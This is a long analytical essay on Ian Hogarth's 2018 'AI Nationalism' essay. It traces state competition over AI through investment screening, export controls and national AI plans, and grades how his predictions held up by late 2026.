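# "AI Nationalism": the 2018 forecast of state-led competition over AI, and how it held up

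## The 2018 essay and the events it drew on

AI nationalism is a kind of geopolitics in which states compete over artificial intelligence and protect their own AI companies. The term spread after the British technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay, *AI Nationalism*, on his website on 13 June 2018. He predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would push governments to support their leading AI companies, block foreign takeovers of them and compete for talent. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For example, given enough photographs of moles that doctors have labelled cancerous or harmless, a program can learn to label new ones.

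Hogarth, an engineer and entrepreneur, writes on his website that he studied engineering at Cambridge and Mandarin in Beijing, and that in 2004 he built an early computer vision system to classify images of cancer biopsies. In 2007 he founded Songkick, a service that helps music fans track concerts, with Pete Smith and Michelle You. According to *AI angel-investor Ian Hogarth* (Thornhill, 2019), a merger in 2015 let him step back from running Songkick, and by April 2019 he had backed some 40 AI start-ups, typically with £5,000 to £10,000 each. In 2018 he and a fellow investor, Nathan Benaich, began an annual survey of AI. The first edition, *State of AI Report 2018*, had a section on politics that covered "the emerging geopolitics of AI".

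So he had a financial stake in the industry he wanted the British government to invest in and protect. He disclosed one holding in the essay, a Canadian maker of cleaning robots. But he also argued that governments should sometimes forbid the sale of start-ups to bigger companies, which could hurt him as an investor, since early investors often get their money back through such sales.

The essay began as a talk, versions of which Hogarth had presented for nine months to AI researchers, investors, politicians and policy makers. He credited early feedback from a 2017 machine learning conference at Ditchley, an English country house that hosts policy discussions. The essay's origin as a talk shows in the text, which moves quickly and relies on a list of dated events.

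### What had happened by June 2018

Hogarth presented the list as the key events so far in an "arms race". He mostly meant the phrase figuratively, for a competition in which each side's gains depend partly on being stronger than its rival. To a lesser extent, he also meant it literally, in reference to autonomous weapons and cyberattacks.

The list begins in 2014, when China launched a National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the "Big Fund", with 138 billion yuan ($21.9 billion) for its semiconductor industry. Elsewhere in the essay, Hogarth cites a Credit Suisse estimate of about $140 billion for total investment, more than six times as much, and does not reconcile the two figures. Progress in machine learning depends on better chips, and he thought chips were probably the weakest part of China's AI strategy. China's semiconductor imports had reached $260 billion a year, more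 than it spent on oil.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Hogarth wrote that sixty million people watched live, and he called the match a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the 1957 Soviet satellite that prompted the United States to spend on science. Go has long been associated with military strategy in China, and Chinese military thinkers began to hold workshops on the match's implications for command and decision-making. South Korea, partly in response, promised $863 million for AI research over five years. When AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in 2017, China blocked live video of the event.

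It is hard to tell from the dates alone how much a board game influenced Chinese policy. Hogarth notes that people in China widely read and discussed the Obama White House's 2016 report on AI. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025), the trade scholar Susan Aaronson puts the start in 2015, when China announced that AI would be a top national priority. She writes that AI nationalism then took hold in the United States and spread to its allies.

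On 20 July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published an English translation within two weeks (*Full Translation*, 2017). The plan's stated ambition was for China to reach a "world-leading level" in AI by 2030 (quoted in DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*).

Several of Hogarth's events concern company purchases. In 2016 Germany failed to prevent a €4.5 billion Chinese takeover of Kuka, which makes industrial robots. To stop such a deal, a government needs investment screening, which is a review of foreign purchases of, or stakes in, domestic companies, with the power to forbid or undo them. In the United States, this screening is done by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of cabinet members and other officials led by the Treasury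 Secretary that considers only national security, according to the US Treasury's *Statement by Secretary Mnuchin on the President's Decision Regarding Broadcom's Takeover Attempt* (2018). Hogarth saw the United States increasingly using CFIUS against Chinese buyers, including in the case of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment with American operations. He lists that case under 2017, but President Obama signed the order blocking the deal in December 2016. In January 2018 France announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval.

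The largest case came in March 2018, when President Trump stopped the $117 billion takeover of the American chip company Qualcomm. Hogarth offers it as an example of tension between the United States and China over semiconductors, but it is an awkward one, because the would-be buyer, Broadcom, was a Singapore company (*Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited*, 2018) and Qualcomm was best known for mobile phone chips. China was involved indirectly. A week earlier, the Treasury had raised concerns about Broadcom's relationships with other foreign entities, some of them probably Chinese. Still, the case mainly shows how far Washington would go to protect a chip company, even from a buyer outside China.

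Then there were the spending plans, which came close together in the spring of 2018. Hogarth gives these figures:

| Government | Date | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| France | March 2018 | €1.5 billion over four years |
| United Kingdom | April 2018 | £600 million "over the coming years" |
| European Commission | April 2018 | a wish to invest €20 billion by 2020 |
| South Korea | May 2018 | $2.2 billion, including six AI institutes and $1 billion for AI chips |

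These sums are hard to compare. Hogarth could not work out Britain's annual spending, and the Commission's number was an aspiration. South Korea expanded the plan it had made after AlphaGo and aimed to join the world's top four in AI by 2022. Also in April, the United States was considering using an emergency-powers law to block business partnerships between American and Chinese companies, which would have gone beyond screening investments.

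Much of what Hogarth forecast was therefore already under way when he published. The US government was blocking takeovers, France had promised to screen them, and half a dozen governments had AI plans. His foresight should be judged against what governments were already doing.

### Early readers

The first responses were warm, and some came from people Hogarth knew. The investor Matt Clifford, whom Hogarth thanks in the essay, called it "superb" that week in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*. Clifford had discussed Hogarth's idea there before, so the phrase "AI nationalism" was in circulation ahead of the essay. He was most interested in the prospect of "AI client states", countries that have no strategic AI capability of their own and have to align with a power that does. Hogarth's example was Zimbabwe, which had agreed to send a database of its citizens' faces to the Chinese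 start-up CloudWalk in return for facial recognition technology. Clifford disagreed with Hogarth's view that the Labour leadership under Jeremy Corbyn cared more about nationalising railways than about DeepMind. He had heard from people close to the leadership that it was seriously interested in radical technology policy.

Journalists tended to present the forecast as a description of the present. The Next Web's *Expert predicts 'AI nationalism' will change geopolitical landscape* (2018), published on 26 June, describes the United States and China as already AI nationalists, and interprets Hogarth's main worry as a duopoly that would force everyone else to pick a sponsor or band together. The following April, Spence (2019) wrote in *The birth of AI nationalism*, in the *New Statesman*, that the prediction did "not appear to be an exaggeration". He first cited Vladimir Putin's remark that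 whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which shows how leaders talked but is rather weak evidence of what they were doing.

The Russian International Affairs Council in Moscow published a longer treatment, *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, which draws on national strategies released up to the end of August 2018. According to the article, the term "AI nationalism" became popular immediately after Hogarth's essay, and China, the United States, India, the United Kingdom and France had announced some form of it. The article also uses "AI nationalization" to mean that governments and companies pool resources and align their goals so that the state gains an advantage abroad. When Hogarth raised the possibility of nationalisation, he meant it in the usual, narrower sense of transferring a company to state ownership.

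### An old idea and a term that moved

Hogarth called the agenda he foresaw "techno-nationalist", an idea much older than AI. Techno-nationalists hold that a nation's power rests on its own technology, which the state should promote and guard. Canada backed a railway across the continent in the 1880s partly to hold the country together. Indonesia set up a state aircraft maker in 1976, and it became a symbol of national pride. People still associate steam power with Britain and chemicals with Germany. Hogarth also argued that machine learning would affect every sector, civilian and military, so the contest over it would be unusually broad.

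Hogarth expected AI nationalism but did not much like it. He called nationalism "a dangerous path" and borrowed George Orwell's 1945 distinction between patriotism, a defensive attachment to one's own way of life, and nationalism, which Orwell thought "inseparable from the desire for power". Hogarth wanted AI to become a global public good eventually, but thought "a kind of AI Patriotism" would serve smaller countries well in the meantime, and he urged Britain to adopt one. He used the terms a little loosely. The measures he recommended to Britain as patriotism, investing in home-grown AI companies and protecting them, were among those he predicted as nationalism, and the difference lay in a country's size and motives.

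Three years later, Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher who then published as Kerry Mackereth, used the term differently in *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, written in 2021 for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. She locates AI nationalism mainly in rhetoric, in the talk of an AI arms race that one side must win outright. Her main example is the 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which states that America "must win" the competition with China and that the contest is also one of values. McInerney dates Hogarth's essay to 2017, but the web address in her reference list contains the correct date.

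She thinks arms-race talk continues a habit from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when Europeans treated machines as a measure of how civilised a people was and used the comparison to justify colonial rule. In her view, such talk presents China and the West as civilisations that cannot coexist, and draws its emotional force from the "Yellow Peril", the old Western fear of Asian people as a threat. She does not defend the Chinese state's AI policies, calls concern about its surveillance urgent and necessary, and offers the racialised form as only one example of how AI and nationalism combine. Her evidence consists of texts, which help explain the rivalry's tone but don't show whether governments adopted the policies on Hogarth's list, since a government's rhetoric about civilisations need not match its policies on investment and companies.

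The AI Now Institute later used the term more broadly. In *AI Nationalism(s)*, Kak (2024) introduces a collection of essays on industrial policy for AI in different countries, meaning state efforts to build up a chosen industry. *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future*, published by E-International Relations, extends the term further to include embedding national values in code.

In 2024, Aaronson's *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* narrowed the term "AI nationalism" to policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, as distinct from policies that advance a country's own. The definition depends on a policy's effects on foreigners, whatever its intent. Her later article gives examples of both kinds of policy. Japan has declared its data-sharing schemes open to foreign companies, while the European Union reserves its "AI factories", publicly funded supercomputers for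 training AI models, for European users. She treats American measures to keep chips, personal data and capital from China as the most extreme case. The chip measures are export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. She compares the American approach to the "beggar thy neighbour" policies of the 1930s, the economist Joan Robinson's label for measures that benefit one nation at the expense of the rest.

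The distinction is useful, but Aaronson does not always keep to it. In the 2025 article she also proposes "AI nationalism" as a better name for what other scholars call AI sovereignty, because she sees such policies as oriented towards the nation. One of the definitions she quotes is a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and a country could build that capacity without harming anyone abroad.

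How common AI nationalism is depends on the definition. Hogarth counts public funding for AI research as one way a state advances its interests in AI, so his definition includes the British and French plans of 2018. Aaronson's 2024 definition would include them only if they put foreign AI at a disadvantage. The blocked sale of Aixtron fits her definition much better. She reports that more than a third of the world's nations have an AI strategy backed by funding or incentives, but that most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies. Those that have tend to be rich and already strong in AI, with the United States, China and the European Union in the lead.

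## The argument and the predictions it makes

Governments were publishing AI strategies in 2018, and Hogarth gave a reason to expect that they would go on to block deals and perhaps take over companies. Judging him means checking that reason too, because a forecast can come true for causes its author did not have in mind.

"AI Nationalism" argues that machine learning affects every part of the economy and the armed forces, and therefore disrupts economies, warfare and science. It predicts that governments, concerned about their strength relative to other countries, will intervene to build up and protect their own AI companies, and that rival governments will then do the same.

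### How the argument works

For the first step, Hogarth borrowed the term "omni-use" from Jack Clark, a writer on AI policy. Technologies with both civilian and military applications, such as nuclear power, are usually called "dual-use", while "omni-use" means that machine learning has applications nearly everywhere. Governments took a leading role in nuclear technology and oil fairly quickly and never gave it up. Hogarth cited America's 6,800 nuclear warheads and 695-million-barrel oil reserve, and expected governments to take the same role in machine learning.

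He then described three kinds of upheaval. Commercial uses of machine learning would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs. Armies would get new weapons and new means of cyberattack. Eventually, more general AI would speed up science itself, which he thought might be the most profound of the three. His example was a country whose lead in AI lets it build the first viable fusion reactor. For each kind, he added that "in the extreme case" the leading country could end up supreme. That qualifier matters because a government has much less reason to forbid a takeover if a lead in AI brings only a modest advantage.

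Countries would feel the upheaval differently. Carmaking accounted for over 10% of Germany's GDP and 4% of Britain's, so self-driving cars mattered more to Germany. Seven American and Chinese companies were taking most of the commercial gains from machine learning: Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. Other countries would be customers and find it hard to tax those companies' profits to support workers who lost their jobs. So even a country with no hope of military supremacy had a reason to intervene.

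Hogarth accepted that states are slow to act, but thought they could have "incredible momentum" once they moved. His example was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and went from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years. He expected rival states to respond to one another in an arms race that would speed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind.

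### Weak points in the argument

Events did not follow this order. Five years after the first State of AI Report, Air Street Press, the publication of Nathan Benaich's investment firm, found little real-world evidence of the mass job losses that people had warned about. By then the United States had put chips at the centre of its export controls. Expecting the upheaval was evidently enough to make governments act. The forecast is therefore more reliable than the argument for it, since leaders who believe that AI will decide their country's future may act whether or not they are right.

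The economic upheaval could also take a long time. In the interview *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell doubted that AI would transform the economy quickly, because past industrial revolutions took decades.

Another difficulty is that Hogarth writes about states as if each had a single will. He quotes the China scholar Jeffrey Ding's report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) and calls it excellent. Ding, writing three months before Hogarth, called it a myth that China's approach to AI was top-down and monolithic. Ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests. The city of Tianjin, for example, announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan came out.

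Ding also thought the main immediate motive for China's AI policy was economic. A government that wants growth might fund AI even if it had no rivals, so public spending on AI is weak evidence of an arms race. But Ding found that Chinese officials followed American AI strategy closely and used it as a reference point, which fits Hogarth's last step better.

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, suggests that rivals respond to policies that might be purely commercial because states can't easily tell civilian AI from military AI. A government that sees a rival subsidise AI has to consider that the money may end up strengthening the rival's army. Official language probably made this suspicion worse. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, written during Trump's first term, describes public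 statements and national plans on both sides that reinforced a sense that one country's gain was the other's loss.

#### Money and research that cross borders

Ding's strongest evidence against a purely national view of AI was how closely the Chinese and American industries were connected. From 2016 to 2017, Chinese investments in American start-ups rose from 19 deals to 31, and American investments in Chinese start-ups rose from 5 to 20. The South African company Naspers owned a third of Tencent. Hogarth quoted these figures and conceded that there was "a weakness" in looking at AI too narrowly through states. DeepMind's first investors came from Silicon Valley and Hong Kong.

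He replied that the consequences of machine learning would be so dramatic that states would have to put their own citizens first. He gave no evidence for this, and it is more or less the conclusion he was arguing for. But Ding's figures are not strong evidence against him, because they count deals rather than money, and the numbers are small. They don't show how much either government would lose by cutting the ties.

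Hogarth left out two of Ding's other examples: researchers in different countries wrote papers together, and China was a major market for American AI hardware. The second turned out to be important because the US government later restricted those sales.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) helps explain how a state can use such a connection against a rival. It begins with a case from May 2018, the month before Hogarth's essay, when President Trump pulled out of the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions. Many of these were on foreign companies that might have no presence in the United States. The sanctions had force largely because of America's place in the global financial network.

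Farrell and Newman's theory starts from the fact that large networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A state with legal authority over a hub and suitable institutions at home can collect information from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut a rival off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. When the United States and its allies agree, they can do both with the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States can collect information without its allies' consent, but it lacks the domestic institutions to cut other countries off.

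Farrell and Newman see economic ties as a source of state power as well as a restraint on it. In their account, a country is strong when others depend on something it controls, so a country whose excellent AI companies run on imported chips is vulnerable. Hogarth, by contrast, mostly thought that a country becomes stronger by having and keeping its own AI companies.

Farrell and Newman associate the older view with the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. In that view, states usually depend on each other, so coercion also hurts the state that uses it. Farrell and Newman tested their own theory on finance and the internet, and say only that anecdotal evidence suggests something similar for supply chains.

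#### Invention and adoption

In later work, Ding questions whether a lead in AI research is worth so much. The *Research* page on his website summarizes his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which is about general-purpose technologies. These have uses in many sectors and keep improving, as electricity did. Ding argues that such a technology makes an economy much stronger only after it has spread through that economy, which takes a long time. The country that gains most is therefore the one that adopts the technology widely, even if another country invented it.

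He compares this theory with the more common one, that a country rises by dominating innovation in new, fast-growing industries. His cases are Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. He finds that adoption explains these cases better than innovation does, and gives much of the credit to education systems and technical associations that spread engineering skills. Three cases are a small sample, though, and AI may spread faster than electricity did.

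Hogarth had considered a similar possibility. He estimated that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, but added that a country might instead need "a lot of competent engineers". If Ding is right, Britain would gain more from getting ordinary businesses to use machine learning well than from keeping a company like DeepMind.

The argument seems weaker for warfare, where one laboratory's discovery could matter before the rest of the economy has caught up. But in a 2023 article, Ding and Allan Dafoe use electricity as a case study to argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces slowly and broadly, and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology.

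But Ding's theory is about which countries benefit, whereas Hogarth predicted what governments would do. Ding argues that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things in the AI race, according to The Wire China, which interviewed him about the book. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* similarly describes governments and companies racing for supremacy without a clear idea of what "winning" would look like. If so, the race may be a mistake, but governments are still competing as Hogarth predicted.

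### The nine policies

Hogarth listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, starting with those that governments had used most often over the previous decade:

1. Fund machine learning research, for example at universities.
2. Help set standards and regulations that suit the country and its companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital, and so invest in AI companies indirectly.
4. Invest in key companies directly.
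5. Become an important customer of national champions, as Chinese local and national government did for the AI company SenseTime.
6. Block foreign acquisitions of domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block partnerships between them and foreign companies.
9. Nationalise the key ones.

He expected "a lot more activity at the bottom of the list" within a few years. Above all, he thought politicians would begin to ask whether to block, or even reverse, purchases of important AI start-ups.

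Hogarth ordered the list by rough impression, without giving counts, and he doesn't say where the bottom begins. The natural break is after the fifth item, because the first five policies mostly help companies and the last four restrict them or take them over. Governments had seldom used those last four, so a few cases would be enough to make "a lot more activity" true. Zhang (2026) reports one from the spring of 2026, when China's main economic planning body blocked Meta's proposed acquisition of Manus, an AI company that began in China.

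The list does not include export controls on chips, which became one of the main instruments of American AI policy. The eighth item comes closest, since a ban on selling chips to a Chinese company does separate it from its American supplier, but a sale is not really a partnership. All nine policies deal with a state's own companies and researchers, or with foreigners who want to buy into those companies, and none is designed to deprive a rival of something it needs.

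Hogarth knew that machine learning depended on chips and that China was weak in them, and he thought that Taiwan and the Korean peninsula would become more fraught for American and Chinese foreign policy. He saw China's weakness mainly as a gap that China would spend money to close. Farrell and Newman's theory suggests that the United States would also exploit this gap, and Hogarth had most of the premises for that conclusion.

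The list also has no item for attracting researchers from abroad, although Hogarth predicts at the start of the essay that states will compete for them.

### Claims that can be checked

Hogarth made his predictions with different degrees of confidence:

| Claim | How he put it |
|---|---|
| AI policy becomes the most important area of government policy | A flat prediction |
| States do more to support national champions, block foreign takeovers and attract talent | A flat prediction |
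| Governments make more use of the policies at the bottom of the list | His "personal belief", for "the next few years" |
| The US government does not take antitrust action against Google and Amazon | A prediction, because "for now" Washington cares more about China |
| Governments spend far more on AI than in 2018 | A belief, with no figure for public spending |
| Researchers stop publishing some key work, to keep it from malicious users | "The most likely outcome" |
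| Taiwan and the Korean peninsula become more contested | A suggestion |
| Countries without AI giants become dependent on America or China | A forecast by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, which Hogarth quotes and likens to colonialism |
| The arms race speeds up AI | "Potentially" in the summary, more firmly later |
| AI nationalism comes before any treatment of AI as a global public good | "Likely" |

These claims are hard to score, partly because almost none has a date. Hogarth's claim about AI policy, for example, can always come true later. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks put time limits on the predictions he published on 1 January 2018, so readers can tell when he is wrong. In *Predictions Scorecard*, he explains that he marked each one "by" a certain date, "no earlier than" a certain date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049.

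The claims also lack probabilities, so a phrase like "my personal belief is" can't be scored as a numerical forecast can. A forecaster should lose more for a confident error than for a hesitant one. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance gets a penalty of 0.81, and one who gave it 60% gets 0.36.

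Finally, many of the claims extend trends that had already begun. For example, the United States was already blocking Chinese takeovers by June 2018, so someone could have correctly predicted that it would continue without any theory of AI.

Such claims can be graded only on a simple scale. As of December 2026, each one came true, partly came true, did not come true, or cannot be judged. That date gives Hogarth extra time, since "the next few years" after 2018 had arguably ended well before then. Each verdict also has to include whether the trend was already visible in June 2018, because a correct forecast of a new trend deserves more credit than a correct forecast that an existing one would continue.

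### Did AI become the most important area of policy?

For this claim to be true, governments would have to put AI ahead of matters such as defence, health and the economy as a whole. They rarely publish such rankings, but China published something close to one in 2016. According to Ding, a State Council plan for emerging industries put AI sixth among 69 major tasks, behind tasks such as network infrastructure and big data. In 2017 the government added AI to its list of scientific "megaprojects", bringing the total to 16, and the premier mentioned it for the first time in his annual report to the legislature. AI was therefore rising among China's priorities before Hogarth wrote, although these were mostly rankings within science and industrial policy.

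By 2026 AI had also become an issue for American voters, mainly because of the data centres that run it. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) records that opposition to data centres became a campaign issue in 2026 and that critics of them won primary elections. Sahay also lists public anger over data centres among the subjects of the interview with Farrell. But this opposition does not show that voters think AI matters more than jobs or prices, or that AI has become a government's top priority.

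AI probably came closest to being the top issue in relations between the United States and China. Zhang's commentary on the two presidents' summit of May 2026 opens with a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the blocked sale of Manus. But AI was still only part of a wider rivalry between the two countries.

A defender of Hogarth could reply that AI policy now runs through trade, energy and defence policy, so a ranking of separate areas misses it. But if all of that counts as AI policy, it is hard to see what could prove the claim wrong.

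The claim had not come true by December 2026. AI did become a much more prominent concern, as Hogarth expected, but this was easy to predict because the trend was already visible in June 2018, at least in China. He also predicted much more than that.

### The predictions with a deadline

Sixteen days after the essay, Benaich and Hogarth (2018) published *State of AI*, their first annual report. It ended with eight testable predictions for the next 12 months, which they graded in 2019. The last four were about geopolitics and overlapped with the essay.

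| Prediction | Mark | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory in China makes a significant research breakthrough | Hit | Chinese teams won the ActivityNet contest and trained an image-recognition model in four minutes |
| DeepMind has a breakthrough in the computer game StarCraft | Hit | Its AlphaStar program beat a leading player 5–0 |
| Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, continues to dominate, with no major alternative | Partial | Yes, but it was unclear how to evaluate this |
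| The first drug discovered with machine learning has positive trial results | Miss | Did not happen |
| American and Chinese technology companies buy European machine learning companies for over $5 billion in total | Miss | Did not happen |
| An OECD government blocks an American or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine learning company worth over $100 million | Miss | Did not happen |
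| Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Miss | Did not happen |
| A major research institution "goes dark", withholding key work because of geopolitical concerns | Hit | MIRI's secrecy and OpenAI's GPT-2 |

Of the eight predictions, three were right, one was partly right and four were wrong, a score of 44% if the partly right one counts as half. One of the four geopolitical predictions was counted as right, but that is doubtful.

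The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had decided to keep its research "non-disclosed by default". OpenAI had at first held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text. Hogarth had predicted that work would be withheld because of geopolitical concerns, but both organisations gave safety as their reason. OpenAI had already said in its April 2018 charter, which Hogarth quotes in the essay, that "safety and security concerns" would lead it to publish less.

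Under the report's current rules, a prediction that is right in direction but fails a specific condition counts as a partial. Marking the last prediction that way lowers the total to 38% and leaves no full hits among the four geopolitical predictions. The first mark in the table also looks generous, since winning a contest and training a model quickly may not amount to a "significant research breakthrough".

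Of the eight predictions, the blocked acquisition is the most useful for judging the essay, because it turns the claim about the bottom of the list into an event with a deadline. The test was demanding because the buyer had to be a technology company from one of two countries, the target had to be a leading machine learning company, and the prediction allowed only a year. Its failure shows that governments moved more slowly than Hogarth and Benaich expected, but it is little evidence about the longer run.

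The chip prediction failed for a similar reason. In a review of its whole record, the State of AI Report (2026) attributes its misses to "timing, more than direction", and cites this prediction as an example because chips were at the centre of export controls by 2022. It accepts that early predictions should still count as misses under a one-year deadline.

In the review, the report's forecasts from 2018 to 2024 also scored higher on industry (75%) than on geopolitics (38%). Only four forecasts were about geopolitics, and Hogarth had left the report by the 2023 edition, so the gap is better evidence of how hard geopolitics is to predict than of his skill as a forecaster.

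Air Street Press later wrote of the chip prediction that it "took us a few years to be proven right". It described the prediction as a forecast that the dispute over semiconductors would escalate quickly and start to involve America's allies. The 2018 report had been more specific, naming Taiwanese and South Korean companies and giving a deadline of 12 months.

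## Blocking foreign takeovers and investment

The sixth and seventh policies on Hogarth's list are blocking foreign acquisitions of AI companies and blocking foreign investment in them. Both depend on investment screening, which spread quickly after 2018. By 2026 Britain had a new screening law, China had rewritten its rules, and all 27 EU countries had a system of their own. Yet governments have stopped very few sales of AI companies. The clearest case came four months after Meta bought Manus, when China ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

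### A screening case, step by step

CFIUS, which screens foreign investment in the United States, has existed since 1975. A case usually starts when the buyer and seller file a full notice or a shorter declaration. Filing is mostly voluntary, but CFIUS's annual report for 2025 describes two main exceptions. Companies must file certain investments in American businesses that develop or make "critical technologies", even if the investor gains no control. This rule generally applies when the business would need an export licence to share its technology with the investor. Companies must also file certain deals that give a foreign government a substantial interest in a business with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

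Companies often file with CFIUS when they don't have to, because it can open a case itself, even after a sale has gone through. That power never expires, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). But once CFIUS has cleared a deal, the government will not normally reopen it unless the companies misled the committee or broke its conditions.

Nine departments and presidential offices review the deal together. They have 30 days to assess a declaration and 45 days to review a notice, which they can follow with an investigation of up to 45 more days. If they refer the case to the president, he has 15 days to decide.

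CFIUS judges whether a deal threatens national security. It considers who the buyer is, for example whether a foreign government controls it, and what the buyer would gain, such as technology with military uses or data about Americans. It has no authority to protect a company simply because the company is valuable, whereas Hogarth wanted Britain to consider keeping DeepMind partly for economic reasons. But American law also lets CFIUS consider the country's technological leadership in areas that affect national security, and a government could argue that much of AI falls into those areas.

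When CFIUS finds a risk, it can let the deal go ahead with conditions. The company might have to withhold certain technical information from its new owner, keep its facilities in the United States or appoint a government-approved director. Only the president can prohibit a deal or force a buyer to sell a company it already owns.

Screening stops more deals than the president prohibits, because companies often give up before a case reaches the president. In 2025 they withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, usually to gain time to consider conditions. They abandoned seven deals because they rejected the proposed conditions or because CFIUS could find none that would work, and three more for commercial reasons.

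Britain relies more on compulsory filing. Under its National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI, and a sale without approval is legally void. A unit in the Cabinet Office examines the notifications, and a minister can "call in" a deal for a full assessment. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains that the minister's final order can impose conditions on the purchase, prohibit it or unwind it. In the EU, national governments decide. The European Commission and other member states can raise concerns, which the deciding government must consider but need not follow.

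### Gaps in screening

Every screening law defines what counts as an investment, and companies can arrange deals to fall outside that definition. The simplest way is to buy a small stake. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), which will replace its 2019 rules, excludes purely financial investments by investors who do not intend to influence the company, but covers those who can materially affect its decisions through a contract, board seats or their power as a supplier. An investor with no formal rights can still learn a lot by talking to the founders, which a reviewer would have trouble detecting.

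A buyer can also acquire a company's staff and technology without buying any shares. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid about $650 million, largely to license its models. Both companies were American, so foreign investment screening did not apply, but a foreign buyer could use the same method. Britain's competition authority later decided that the hiring counted as a merger and cleared it. A law can evidently cover such deals if its definitions are broad enough.

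British screening law also covers assets, including intellectual property. The government's first prohibition under the 2021 Act, in July 2022, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Still, none of these laws prevents an engineer from taking a job with a foreign company.

Companies can also use location to get around controls on takeovers. The EU's 2019 rules did not cover purchases that a foreign company made through a subsidiary inside the EU, and a buyer could enter the single market through a country that had no screening. The new regulation covers both cases. A company can also move abroad before it sells itself, as Manus did.

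### How AI entered the rules

In November 2018, France issued a decree extending its screening of foreign investment to research and development in AI, robotics, cybersecurity and chips, as it had promised that January. The decree took effect in January 2019.

In August 2018, two months after Hogarth's essay, the United States enacted the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). It introduced compulsory filing and let CFIUS review some investments that give the investor no control but do provide a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to non-public technical information. Members of Congress had proposed the bill in November 2017, so Hogarth could have known about it when he wrote. FIRRMA has no separate category for AI companies, but it covers them if, for example, their technology is subject to certain export controls or they hold sensitive personal data. In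 September 2022 President Biden ordered CFIUS to consider AI explicitly when judging a deal's effect on American technological leadership.

The EU's 2019 regulation on screening foreign investment took effect in 2020. It encouraged member states to set up screening and gave them a way to discuss cases with one another and the Commission, according to White & Case's *New EU FDI Regulation will come into force in January 2028*. It listed AI among the technologies that governments could consider, but did not require them to screen anything. From 17 January 2028, the 2026 revision will require them to make foreign investors get authorisation before investing in certain AI, chip and quantum companies, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026).

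The AI part of that requirement is narrow, focusing on general-purpose AI relevant to space or defence, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. A start-up whose AI reads medical scans would probably fall outside it, although a member state can adopt stricter rules. Britain is moving in a similar direction. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) describes proposals to narrow compulsory notification for AI and expand it for data centres. That may be sensible, since so many ordinary companies now use AI that using it no longer distinguishes the sensitive ones.

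China's current security review rules date from January 2021. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning body, runs the review with the commerce ministry. The rules cover foreign investments in important information technology and other key technologies if the investor gains control.

The United States has also begun to restrict American investment in China. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from some investments in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology or AI, and required them to report others. For AI, the ban depends partly on how a system is used, such as for military purposes or mass surveillance, and partly on how much computation is used to train it. The general threshold is 10^25 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it is 10^24. In December 2025 Congress passed a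 law to strengthen the legal basis for these restrictions.

Hogarth's list has no equivalent of these outbound rules. They resemble export controls, but they deny a rival capital and investors' expertise rather than goods.

### The latest figures

Prohibitions are rare in all the systems that publish figures:

| | Period | Filings or cases | Allowed with conditions | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
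| United States | 2025 | 347 | 15 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,324 | 8 | 1 |
| EU member states | 2025 | 4,773 | 9% of cases formally screened | About 1% of cases formally screened |

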